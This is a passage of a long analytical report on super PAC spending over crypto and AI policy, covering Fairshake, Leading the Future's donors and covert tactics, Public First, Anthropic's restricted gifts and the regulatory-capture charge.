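Deterrence is harder to rule out. Fairshake already had its $85 million, and Porter had already lost, when Congress passed the measure that Biden vetoed, so fear of the fund may have contributed even to the "existing" bipartisan support. The later history of the CLARITY Act suggests that this fear had limits. The bill, the industry's top priority, would have settled how the government regulates crypto assets in general. It passed the House in July 2025 with 78 Democratic votes. In September 2026, when Fairshake had more money than it had in 2024, the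 Senate failed to advance the bill. The vote was 49 to 50, with 60 needed and no Democrats in favor, according to White's *Activity tagged "crypto lobby"*.

Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, takes the vote as evidence that record spending could not buy the industry its main goal. The vote at least shows that Fairshake's money was not enough. Trump's crypto dealings had made the subject more partisan by then. Local banks also worried about competition from stablecoins, and two of the three Republicans who voted no had cited farmers who depend on those banks for loans. A well-funded industry may do much better when no other organized interest objects.

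### Brown's return and the 2026 record

Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026, against the Republican incumbent Jon Husted. He had become milder about crypto, calling it "a part of America's economy". This is some of the best evidence that crypto's political spending deters critics, though it concerns only what Brown said, not how he would vote. Crypto super PACs still spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and another $24 million opposing Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Other critics have less reason to soften their positions if they expect to be attacked anyway.

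Brown won decisively. The ad-tracking firm AdImpact had projected that all sides would spend $749 million on the race, News From The States reported. If that was about right, crypto money made up around 9% of the spending, close to its share in 2024. It opposed Brown in the same state both times, but he lost narrowly in 2024, a Republican year, and won this time in a Democratic one. Two races are limited evidence, but they suggest that the national mood mattered more than the ads.

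A Fairshake spokesman nonetheless told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) sorted the races by how competitive they were and reached a very different conclusion.

| Measure | Fairshake network, 2026 primaries and general election | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All races, spokesman's count | 86 of 93 | 92% |
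| Races where its candidate was favored, White's count | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive races, White's count | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Money, White's count | About half of $154.5 million went to winners | About 50% |

The spokesman and White mostly agree about who won, since White's two groups add up to 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%, but they disagree about what to count. The spokesman's figure gives a safe House seat the same weight as the Ohio Senate race, and Fairshake's candidates were expected to win four-fifths of the races. White gives the example of a super PAC that spends $200,000 on each of nine certain winners and $64 million on one loser. It can advertise a 90% win rate even though 97% of its money went to the loser.

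The count of competitive races comes closest to measuring influence, but it doesn't account for each candidate's chances without the money. Ten wins in 18 is about what coin tosses would produce, yet a super PAC that gave hopeless candidates an even chance would have the same record and would be very influential.

The dollar measure depends heavily on Ohio. If Husted had won, the share of Fairshake's money that backed losing candidates would have dropped from about half to well under a quarter, while the spokesman's count would have risen from 86 wins to 87. The dollar measure still shows where Fairshake's strategists thought their money was needed. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) provides a check on this measure by reporting that, as of the day after the election, Fairshake had won three of the six House races in which it spent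 $1 million or more.

Crypto super PACs did better in competitive primaries than in competitive general elections. White finds that they spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and that $30.8 million of it backed winners. Their largest failure was in Illinois, where they spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic Senate primary and then the seat. Fairshake won one of the four competitive general elections. It spent almost $13.5 million to protect Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a member of the Banking Committee, from the independent Dan Osborn. Osborn had also spoken positively of crypto, so the industry might have done reasonably well with either candidate in office.

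### From crypto to AI

Andreessen Horowitz funded both the crypto and AI industries' super PACs. The Brennan Center says that Andreessen and Horowitz gave crypto super PACs $70 million in the 2024 cycle. White reports $47 million for 2024 and another $24 million for Fairshake's 2026 campaign, so the two sources probably agree on the total but divide it differently between cycles. By the end of March 2026, the firm had also given $50 million to Leading the Future, the AI super PAC. Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, has been a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake and is one of Leading the Future's two leaders. The Nation (2026) points out that Leading the Future also copied Fairshake's structure of two affiliates, one for each party.

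The betting industry also has its own super PAC, Win for America, which FanDuel and DraftKings created to keep sports betting legal. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026), a Public Citizen study, found that crypto, technology and online betting companies gave super PACs $294 million through March 2026, or 57% of what all corporations gave them. About $175 million of that went to three single-industry super PACs: $82 million to Fairshake, $50 million to Leading the Future and $43 million to Win for America. The study excludes gifts from individuals, money for state-level super PACs and money passed through dark-money groups. Public Citizen wants to abolish super PACs, and "corporate supremacist" is its own label, but the sums come from FEC filings.

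The method could work less well for AI than it did for crypto, and probably the main reason is that voters pay more attention to AI. Few Americans own crypto, and in 2024 a legislator could vote with the industry without many constituents noticing. AI, by contrast, comes up in arguments about jobs and electricity bills. In a Politico poll of 2,035 adults, nearly two-thirds wanted strict congressional oversight of AI, according to Particle.news' *Tech-Backed Super PACs Top $100 Million as Polls Show Voter Distrust*. Only 9% had heard of Leading the Future, and only 3% had heard of Fairshake. The poll does not show how many people would change their vote over AI, but a legislator who sides with the AI industry has more to explain to constituents than one who sided with crypto in 2024. Even crypto had become less obscure by 2026, when several progressive Democrats won primaries after attacking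 their opponents' crypto ties.

Crypto companies were also more united than AI companies are. They broadly wanted the same laws, and in 2024 most of the big donors gave to the same network. They have since disagreed over party politics. The Winklevoss twins, who own the Gemini exchange, gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024. For 2026 they gave it nothing and put more than $21 million into a group that backs Trump's allies. AI companies disagree about regulation, and Anthropic has funded groups that support candidates who want stricter rules. A legislator who writes an AI safety bill might therefore have a super PAC to defend them, whereas Porter and Brown had no rival crypto super PAC on their side in 2024.

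## Leading the Future: donors, structure and aims

Leading the Future grew out of conversations in early 2025 about how to get policies friendly to the AI industry. The conversations involved Greg Brockman; Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer; and Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter very critical of OpenAI. Lehane had helped build Fairshake while he worked with Coinbase. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy circles think Lehane also picked Josh Vlasto as one of Leading the Future's two leaders, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked.

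### Stated aims

Leading the Future went public in late August 2025. In its launch announcement, Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group said it would be "the political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry". It promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation, help China gain the lead in AI or delay the technology's benefits, as well as the people who support such policies. It did not name a specific rule it wanted Congress or the states to adopt.

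The Wall Street Journal expected Leading the Future to agree mostly with David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected that summer.

Vlasto is a Democrat. His co-leader, Zac Moffatt, was digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. They planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The legislatures of the first three have since passed AI safety bills.

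### The committees and the nonprofit

The main super PAC mainly sends money to two others, Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. The main super PAC had reported no independent expenditures of its own by early June 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

Leading the Future has two arms, so the same donors can pay for contradictory messages. In the Bellingcat investigation *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) describes a Think Big ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA". American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Neither ad mentioned AI. Koltai also shows that Leading the Future's rivals do the same thing.

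The network also includes smaller committees. In early 2026 the main super PAC gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, which works on state politics. A newer super PAC, Building the Future, promotes data centers. It reported no donations through September 30, but by mid-October it had spent $400,000 to support Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The money presumably arrived after the reporting deadline.

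Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) dark-money group. At the launch, Leading the Future said its nonprofits would develop policy, score legislators, organize supporters and respond to critics. In 2025, Build American AI and the super PAC ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, told Transformer that Leading the Future funds the nonprofit.

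Some of the nonprofit's methods were covert. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that a marketing agency working for Build American AI was offering influencers sums such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The agency had unwittingly made Lorenz the same offer. In June, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Obsolete describes two accounts that Lorenz and the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, had linked to the nonprofit. One mocked people who fear AI, while the other posed as someone with those fears and posted violent imagery, apparently to discredit them.

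The admission does not prove that anyone at Build American AI ordered those posts. Moffatt and Vlasto's organization had already blamed a vendor in a separate case, where a contractor used a platform of AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics. But the agency in the influencer campaign told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto, which makes it harder to attribute all of this to unsupervised contractors.

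### Who paid

Four people gave more than 99% of the $75.5 million that the main super PAC had reported receiving by March 31, 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, half of it in 2025 and half in early 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million, all of it in 2025. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave $100,000.

Some accounts attribute the $50 million to Andreessen Horowitz and some attribute it to the firm's two founders, but it is the same money. Transformer lists it under the founders' names.

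The group also named Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway as supporters when it launched. Transformer's list of donors includes Perplexity, which gave $100,000, but neither man is among the five largest. Donors outside the top five gave a total of only about $400,000. Lonsdale and Conway may have given to another part of the network, or they may have given fairly little, in which case naming them made the group look more broadly funded than it is.

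### Why the totals disagree

The group's public fundraising totals have been far higher than those in its FEC filings. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), but its filings for that year showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). In April it increased its claim to more than $140 million for the whole network, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The later balances below come from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) and from Hashim and Irwin.

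| Date | Pledged or claimed by the group | Received, from FEC filings | Spent or passed on | Left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $100 million committed | – | – | – | Georgia CEO |
| December 31, 2025 | $125 million raised | $50.8 million | $10 million passed to the two party arms | $49.6 million, with affiliates | CNBC (claim); Transformer (transfers); Bloomberg Law (rest) |
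| March 31, 2026 | More than $140 million raised, with affiliates | $75.5 million since launch, main super PAC | $24.4 million since launch, including $23 million passed to affiliates | $51.1 million, main super PAC | Axios (claim); Transformer (rest) |
| June 30, 2026 | – | – | Another $20 million passed to the two party arms | $31.5 million, main super PAC | Axios |
| September 30, 2026 | – | No new donations in the quarter, main super PAC | $28.4 million spent by the network as of mid-October | More than $20 million, with affiliates | Hashim and Irwin |

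Pledges appear in filings only once donors pay them. Leading the Future had said, for example, that the Brockmans would give $50 million in total, but it received only $25 million.

Donors can also give to parts of the network other than the main super PAC. Build American AI does not have to name its donors, and state committees generally file with state authorities. The Brockmans' unpaid $25 million explains much of the $65 million gap between the April claim and the March filing. The other $40 million could be gifts to the nonprofit or affiliates, more unpaid pledges, or some mixture of these, but public records do not show which. Very little of the missing money seems to have reached the main super PAC later. From April through June its balance fell by about the amount it passed to Think Big and American Mission, and from July through September it received nothing.

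Even some careful accounts differ on how much donors gave. Koltai cites FEC filings for a total of $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, but the gifts Transformer lists under those names add up to $75 million. Koltai's total matches Leading the Future's own figure for 2025. It also equals the Brockmans' $25 million plus the Andreessen Horowitz money counted twice, once for the firm and once for its founders.

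Spending totals can count the same money twice. If the main super PAC sends $5 million to Think Big and Think Big spends it on ads, both committees report spending $5 million, so the total is $10 million for $5 million worth of ads. Nearly all of the $24.4 million that the main super PAC had spent by March was transfers. In the fall, Hashim and Irwin put the network's remaining cash at more than $20 million, while The Intercept put it at $34 million two weeks later. They may have counted different committees.

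### Two companies in Delaware

Think Big and American Mission pass most of their money to two companies in Delaware. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites The Intercept's findings that American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million since December through Summit Ridge Media Group, and that Think Big had spent $21.3 million through Lantern Production Consultants. The combined $38.7 million covered ad production, media placement, consulting and other services, and is nearly as much as the $40 million that Leading the Future had transferred to the two super PACs.

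Super PACs must publicly disclose whom they pay, including consultants, pollsters and advertisers. On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint alleging that two companies paid by AI industry-funded super PACs are shells that hide the real recipients (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Each company was formed shortly after the super PAC that pays it, and in the watchdog's view, neither looks like a genuine business dealing at arm's length. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that the two companies registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their official addresses.

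These details are suspicious, but they do not prove a violation. A super PAC can hire one contractor to run its advertising, and that contractor can hire others. The dispute is over whether Summit Ridge and Lantern do real work themselves or exist only to keep other names out of the reports. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, suggested that the vendors may not want to be identified.

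The arrangement conceals who made the ads and did the polling, but super PACs separately report which candidates the money helped. The vendors' names matter for enforcing the ban on coordination, because a consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC could pass the campaign's plans to the super PAC. There is no evidence that this happened here, but outsiders cannot easily check.

Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics are legal, according to The Intercept, and did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. In late October the FEC could not act on the complaint because it lacked a quorum of commissioners. The whole campaign therefore passed without an official decision on whether the super PACs had broken the rule.

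### Trouble at OpenAI

Brockman has said he gave his money in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it has never donated to a super PAC. But this distinction may not have mattered much in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist there, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. He thought this was because OpenAI's top executives fund the super PAC. Brockman had encouraged that view by telling Wired in February 2026 that his political gifts served OpenAI's mission.

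Leamer went further, telling Transformer in a text message on May 3 that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the Brockmans had given anything to Build American AI. Leading the Future said that no part of its network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman's gift to the super PAC, in which case a senior person in the network did not distinguish between the company and its president either.

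OpenAI's own employees were among the critics. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the group. OpenAI responded on June 1 by publishing *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which stated, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views." The statement also criticized astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one. Build American AI's admission about the anonymous accounts came days later. Some employees welcomed the statement, and one of them, the researcher Shantanu Jain, said staff could now show it to congressional aides.

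About ten days after the statement, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had become. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public only on September 30, when The New York Times reported it (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In July, a group of OpenAI employees had said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that wants stricter rules.

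*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to staff pressure, and Brockman's message supports that explanation. But Leading the Future had expected the second $25 million by the end of March, so the payment was already late when employees confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may have been hesitating for other reasons. He also said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

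Sam Altman had acknowledged by early October that AI money in politics was not working, according to *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall. Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said that Conway regretted ever giving to Leading the Future. Conway had also been furious with Fairshake in August 2024 over a $12 million outlay, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). Hashim and Irwin think that both groups made the mistake of recruiting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan spending.

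Investors and the executives of frontier AI developers are awkward political partners because they have to satisfy different people. OpenAI depends on scarce researchers who can easily find other jobs, and many of them worry about AI's dangers. Andreessen Horowitz has no comparable workforce to placate, and its founders kept donating after the Brockmans stopped.

Their policies also diverged. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter Illinois bill, SB 315. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed SB 315. Build American AI endorsed the bill shortly after OpenAI did, even though Andreessen Horowitz's founders had supplied two-thirds of the super PAC's reported funds. This suggests that money alone does not decide the super PAC's positions, but the bill had already passed by then,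 so the endorsement did Andreessen Horowitz little harm.

### The group's case for itself

Leading the Future's best defense is partly that wealthy people with business interests may lawfully take part in politics, and that its opponents also use super PACs and a nonprofit. Moffatt and Vlasto also say they want national rules rather than no rules. In April 2026 they said they would judge candidates by their commitment to a national framework that creates jobs and "protects the safety of users, families, and communities". Vlasto told CNBC that the group did not oppose state laws as such, and cited its support for New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers.

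Some of its spending fits this account. In May it endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). In the fall it spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. A group that only wanted to punish anyone who favored regulation would not have helped these candidates. But helping them is also a fairly cheap way to gain allies, particularly in races they were likely to win anyway.

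The candidates a group opposes are better evidence of what it cannot accept than those it supports. CNBC counted 28 congressional candidates that Leading the Future had backed by early July and named only one it had opposed, Alex Bores. The group spent about $8 million against Bores, a New York Assembly member running for Congress who had helped lead the RAISE Act through the legislature.

The group opposed Bores while supporting the law he had helped to pass. Bores had wanted a tougher version, but Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it. According to CNBC, the group opposed Bores in large part because he had pushed for the stronger version.

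The group's decision to target Bores is hard to reconcile with the claim that it objects mainly to a patchwork of state laws. As a member of Congress, Bores could not have written more state laws. He could have voted against preemption, which would give supporters of uniform rules a reason to oppose him. But he could also have pushed for strict national rules, and a group that cared only about uniformity would not have objected to those. Targeting him suggests that the group also cares a great deal about how strict the national rules would be.

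Hashim and Irwin write that Leading the Future backed overriding state AI laws without replacing them with an equivalent federal standard. Moffatt and Vlasto's later statements about a national framework sound more demanding, but they do not specify whether frontier developers would have to test their models, submit to audits or pay meaningful penalties.

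## Anthropic, Public First and the money for stricter rules

In November 2025, three months after Leading the Future launched, former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, started a rival network called Public First. They planned to spend $50 million to $100 million on the 2026 elections, according to Eth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. Eth had earlier expected the AI industry to dominate AI policy much as the crypto industry had dominated crypto policy, and saw Public First as a serious obstacle to that.

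### Public First's committees and accounts

The network consists of a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The third, a bipartisan super PAC also called Public First, has passed most of its money to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The nonprofit funds the super PACs, so most of the donors stay anonymous. Leading the Future's network works the other way, with the super PAC funding the nonprofit.

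When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the nonprofit, it listed four priorities that the two share. They want export controls on AI chips, rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and more openness from frontier developers about how they manage risks. They also support a federal framework, but oppose preempting state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Like Leading the Future's framework, the list does not specify audits or penalties. Public First also sends candidates a questionnaire that covers child protection, jobs and whistleblowers, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

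Carson told Axios in April 2026 that the nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash. By June 30 it said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of that in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). These are the group's own figures. FEC filings cover only the super PACs, and Transformer and its page *Defending Our Values PAC* give these accounts for the two party arms through September 30, 2026:

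| Super PAC | Raised | Part that came from Public First Action | Spent | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.7 million | $15.4 million | $20.1 million | $0.7 million |
| Defending Our Values | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | $7.8 million | $0.6 million |

The nonprofit therefore supplied about four-fifths of what the two super PACs raised. By December 1 the super PACs had spent $26.4 million on independent expenditures, more than half of it for Alex Bores.

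Other trackers give quite different totals. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page of Molly White's spending tracker, at one point showed the network raising $12.9 million and spending $23.3 million. The spending figure was probably higher because super PACs report large ad purchases sooner than donations.

Transformer, which is usually much harder on the industry's side, criticized the donors' anonymity in the spring. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that Anthropic, the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, had barred the use of its gift in federal elections. At least $5.5 million that the nonprofit had sent to super PACs must therefore have come from donors it would not name. By the same reasoning, the September accounts put that amount at more than $23 million.

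Transformer found this ironic for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI issue, and noted that Leading the Future names everyone who gives to its super PACs. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000 to the network's super PAC, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Such an arrangement is legal and common, but it prevents outsiders from checking whose interests most of this money serves.

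### Anthropic's gifts and their condition

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on February 12, 2026. Its announcement said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, and mentioned no limit on using it in elections. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money was for backing candidates.

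On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, for a total of $40 million. It said that neither gift could pay for efforts to influence federal, state or local candidate elections. Transformer's report in the spring suggests that a condition on federal elections already existed, but of Anthropic's two announcements, only the one in July mentions such a condition.

Dario Amodei, however, personally gave $1 million on May 4 to the super PAC Public First, which exists to influence elections. Five Anthropic employees gave it about $2.2 million in June, nearly half of that from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. During the same quarter, the super PAC gave $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios, and that committee spent most of its money on Bores. Anthropic's chief executive and staff therefore helped pay for election ads, even if the company did not.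 Congressional offices that treated Greg Brockman's money as OpenAI's have as much reason to treat Amodei's as Anthropic's.

A condition on Anthropic's gift can control how Public First Action spends that money, but not how the nonprofit spends other donors' money. If the group keeps Anthropic's money in a separate account and uses it for polling, policy staff and general advertising, an auditor with access to the books could confirm that none of that money bought election ads.

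Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can pay for all its planned education work with the gift and spend the entire $30 million on elections, doubling its election budget while meeting the company's condition. If it had planned to spend all $30 million on elections anyway, the gift would add $20 million to its education budget and nothing to its election budget. To know the effect of Anthropic's condition, one would need to know what Public First Action would have done without the money.

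Restricted gifts also help a nonprofit stay within the tax limit on political activity, because spending more on education raises the amount it may spend on candidates.

The timing of the nonprofit's transfers fits the idea that Anthropic's gift freed up other money. Citation Needed lists one $50,000 transfer to the super PACs before the gift, and $5.5 million between February 17 and 24, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. But Texas and North Carolina held primaries in early March, and both party arms spent there, so the nonprofit might have made these transfers that week in any case.

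Education is also hard to separate from campaigning. On the day of Anthropic's first announcement, Public First Action launched an ad in Tennessee that supported two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's technology bills. Blackburn was running for governor, and Reuters named her as one of the candidates the group was backing. An ad like this can both inform people about a bill and help its sponsor win. There is no evidence that Anthropic's money paid for it, but whether such an ad counts as education depends on how a recipient interprets "influence".

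### The smaller groups

Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 under two progressive organizers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix. It has wider aims than Public First. According to Blavity, Thomas spoke of stopping an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector". Constantin (2026) described it in *Guardrails Alliance* as a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions. It had nearly $400,000 in the bank at the end of June and had spent almost $300,000 on Bores, so the $5 million was probably a budget or a set of pledges.

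Seven OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000 by mid-July (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found in FEC filings through the end of June that two of them had given $205,000. The donations were small, though they mattered more inside OpenAI. In the fall, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million in spending against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had backed: two Republicans and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). It also spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary.

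You Can Push Back is mostly the project of Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple. He gave the super PAC $3 million on April 10 and $500,000 on April 21, according to Follow the Crypto's *Chris Larsen*. The New York Times reported that he meant to spend $3.5 million to help Bores, according to a summary by AI Directory. White reports that the super PAC also spent $977,000 on Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat, in his House primary. Larsen has funded some of the opposition to a method that Ripple helped develop by funding Fairshake.

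The conservative Alliance for a Better Future is harder to classify. Its launch release, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), calls for safeguards and legal liability for AI companies. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused the companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" while eliminating state protections. The release is mainly about chatbots that harm children and about workers, with little on the catastrophic risks that concern Anthropic. It names five of the nine organizations on the group's policy council, including the Heritage Foundation. The group promises to spend at least $10 million in 2026, but the release names no donors.

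The group's polling is less persuasive than it looks. Voters preferred, by 77% to 13%, a candidate who wanted safeguards over one who said the country could not restrict AI at all because China would get ahead. Few politicians would describe their own position as the second candidate did.

Its election spending also only loosely matches its platform. White reports just over $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan's Senate race, $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine and smaller sums for Republicans in Iowa and Kansas. The Kansas ad supported Senator Roger Marshall, promoted AI and warned that politicians like Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". Partisanship probably mattered too. A group that cared mainly about getting stricter rules would have little reason to frighten voters about people who want them, even if it distrusted Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez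 to write them.

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic super PAC that also favors regulation, was attacking Marshall in the same race. It put $2.5 million into ads against him and Ohio's Jon Husted, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). A combined total of money "for AI safety" can therefore be misleading, because some of it went to opposing sides of the same race.

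### A counterweight to richer opponents

Public First's leaders argue that legislators who want AI rules need protection from the industry's money. Carson said in June that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Anthropic cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The poll is fair evidence that the public wants more regulation, but not that it wants any particular rule, such as mandatory audits.

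Leading the Future raised more than Public First, but the gap was smaller than the super PAC filings suggest. At the end of June, Leading the Future's main super PAC held $31.5 million, while Public First's three super PACs together held about $2.1 million. Those figures exclude the reserves of Public First Action, which could refill Public First's super PACs at any time. The two networks' election spending was close. Leading the Future's network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, and Public First's had spent $26.4 million by December 1. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts their combined spending on the primaries at $50.7 million. Public First was therefore a counterweight to Leading the Future, and the candidates it defended were not necessarily outspent.

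### The charge of regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, before Public First existed and while he was still at the White House, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has his own interests in the issue.

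Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026. He had also accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states, according to 404 Media, but that complaint is about ideology and has little to do with regulatory capture.

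Anthropic would probably pay for a campaign like Public First's whether it was worried about AI or wanted to handicap its competitors, so the donations alone don't show which motive it had. The content of the rules is better evidence. A company that wanted the barriers George Stigler described would seek rules that cost it little and its competitors a lot. It would be less keen on strict rules that applied to itself but exempted small firms.

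| Policy Anthropic has backed | Does it bind Anthropic? | Effect on small developers | Possible commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Small, since Anthropic already published a safety plan |
| Compulsory testing, independent evaluation and civil penalties | Yes | None unless they build models that pose catastrophic risk | New frontier developers would face similar costs with less revenue |
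| Government power to slow or block dangerous models | Yes | None unless they build such models | Established companies may deal with a regulator more easily |
| Tighter chip export controls and curbs on unauthorized distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs | Only slightly | Little direct effect | Holds back Chinese competitors |

Sacks's claim about start-ups does not fit SB 53 well, because the law has a revenue threshold. Many start-ups are also Anthropic's customers, building products on models like Claude, so Anthropic would gain little from ruining them. Its main American competitors are OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and Google and Meta can afford compliance at least as easily as Anthropic.

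The charge is more plausible for companies that want to join the frontier, and for developers that let anyone download their models. The stronger rules that Anthropic endorsed in July 2026 matter more to them than SB 53 does. A government that can block a release has some control over entry, which is what someone applying Stigler's theory would look for. Anthropic would be subject to that power too, perhaps first, because its models are so capable. But it would have more lawyers, more safety researchers and better contacts in Washington than a newcomer. Whether this is an unfair advantage depends on details such as how long reviews take, who sets the tests and whether a company can appeal.

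In 2024 Anthropic objected to parts of SB 1047 that would have let courts act before any harm had occurred, but by July 2026 it wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models before release. It explained that capabilities had advanced so fast that transparency was no longer enough, and said one of its own models had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to want stronger rules, though a skeptic could answer that Anthropic had also become one of the world's most valuable private companies in those two years, so it could bear such rules much more easily.

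Some of the other donors have no obvious stake in Anthropic. Cohen works at a university, one Google DeepMind engineer gave Public First $250,000, and the OpenAI employees who funded Guardrails Alliance were supporting limits on their own employer. A plan to enrich Anthropic does not explain any of these gifts very well. They show that these donors want rules similar to those Anthropic wants, but Anthropic's own motives could still be different. Donations from Anthropic's employees are weaker evidence of disinterested support, because those employees would normally own shares in the company.

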